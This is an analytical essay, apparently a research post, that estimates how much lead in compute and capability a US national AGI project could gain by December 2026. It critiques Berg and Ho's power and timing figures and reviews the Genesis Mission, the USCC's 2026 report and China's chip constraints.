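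The 7.4 gigawatt estimate may be much too low. Berg and Ho list 40% utilisation among their assumptions, but a chip that reaches 40% of its theoretical speed still draws most of its full power. If they reduced the power in proportion, the requirement would be closer to 18 gigawatts, or twice the planned gas capacity. Power could then be a bottleneck after all, at least for a project that put all its chips in one place.

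They are more cautious about time, because a developer normally works up to a very expensive training run through a series of smaller tests. They suggest this process is partly why GPT-4.5 was late, although it needed only a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A 500-fold increase would mean almost three tenfold steps in two and a half years. If OpenAI's experience is typical, a project could have the chips ready well before its researchers knew how to use them in a single run.

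War could also hinder such a project. A government would be most likely to start one during a confrontation with China, perhaps over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. A war there could cut off the chip supply just when the project had unlimited money, although it would also make the government more determined. Berg and Ho also leave out the effect of the project's own orders on chip prices. This effect would matter less if the project took over existing chips instead of buying new ones.

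### What a project could add in December 2026

Private spending has since overtaken the Apollo budget that Berg and Ho used. The five largest hyperscalers spent about $230 billion in their latest quarter, nearly as much as the national project would have spent in a year. The table compares yearly spending at each programme's peak with the hyperscalers' expected total for 2026. The last row uses the GDP figure from Berg and Ho's calculation.

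| Programme | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| NIH, 2003 | about 0.2% |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% |
| NASA during Apollo | 0.8% |
| Five hyperscalers' capex, 2026 | about 2.5% |

The hyperscalers spend some of this abroad and some on things other than AI, but their AI spending alone is well above Apollo's share. If the government added $244 billion a year and spread it across the industry, total spending would rise by about a third. If training compute rose by the same proportion, models would be little more than a month ahead of trend.

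A project would therefore have to rely mainly on concentrating compute. Berg and Ho's one-year lead is again a lead in compute, which amounts to six or seven months in capability. Merging only the five leading AI developers would produce a slightly smaller lead, because together they had about 3.6 times as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. If the project also took over the chips that serve customers, it might double its compute again and get nine or ten months ahead, but it would lose the revenue that helps pay for those chips.

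Research would add to the lead over time. Greenblatt's formula implies that 4.5 times the R&D compute, with the same number of researchers, would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. That would add nearly five months of progress in the first year if improvements don't become harder to find. A merger could also bring together researchers who now repeat each other's experiments in secret. But several companies now try different approaches, and one large project might settle on the wrong one. Companies would also lose time at the start while they moved their staff, code and chips into a single organisation, for much the same reason that new laboratories disrupted biomedical research.

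These estimates are rough, but a lead of about a year looks more realistic than one of several years. A government that began today, in December 2026, would have only about twelve months to combine the companies' chips, test its methods and finish a 100-day run before Berg and Ho's deadline.

### Projects under way

No programme the US government had announced by December 2026 matches the commission's proposal. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents it as the country's main programme for AI in science, involving 15 federal agencies, the national laboratories, companies and universities.

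Officials compare the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but it is far smaller than the proposed AGI project and has a different purpose. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years, not to train a larger chatbot. In July 2026, the Department of Energy chose the first 278 research projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19. The federal government has committed just over $5 billion, an amount the five hyperscalers spend in about two days. Several AI developers have also committed $2.4 billion in compute, according to Townhall. This support goes from companies to the government's programme, the reverse of what the commission proposed.

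The government also has a new Super Intelligence Force, but this is a coordinating body. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it has 120 days to advise the President on matters such as AI risks, cybersecurity and standards for advanced models. The force could recommend a national project, but its known tasks concern risks and rules.

The commission has shifted at least part of its attention to China's supply chain. None of the ten chapters in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is about an AGI project, and the main AI chapter covers China's attempt to control every stage from chips to models. The report makes 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

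China clearly supports its AI industry, but outsiders know less about whether it has a single AGI project. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that releasing Chinese models for anyone to download is a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital. Supporting many competing companies does not amount to a consolidated project, though a government could keep the early stages of one secret. Aschenbrenner imagined a coalition of democracies pooling their scientists and chips, but that would depend on an American project, which the US government has not announced.

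A sudden rise in spending would also buy less in China than in the United States. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the USCC found that China still had significantly less computing power, mainly because of American export controls. Chinese chip makers still face bottlenecks in making processors and memory. If the Chinese government wanted a much larger training run soon, it would probably gain more from combining the chips its companies already have than from trying to buy new ones.
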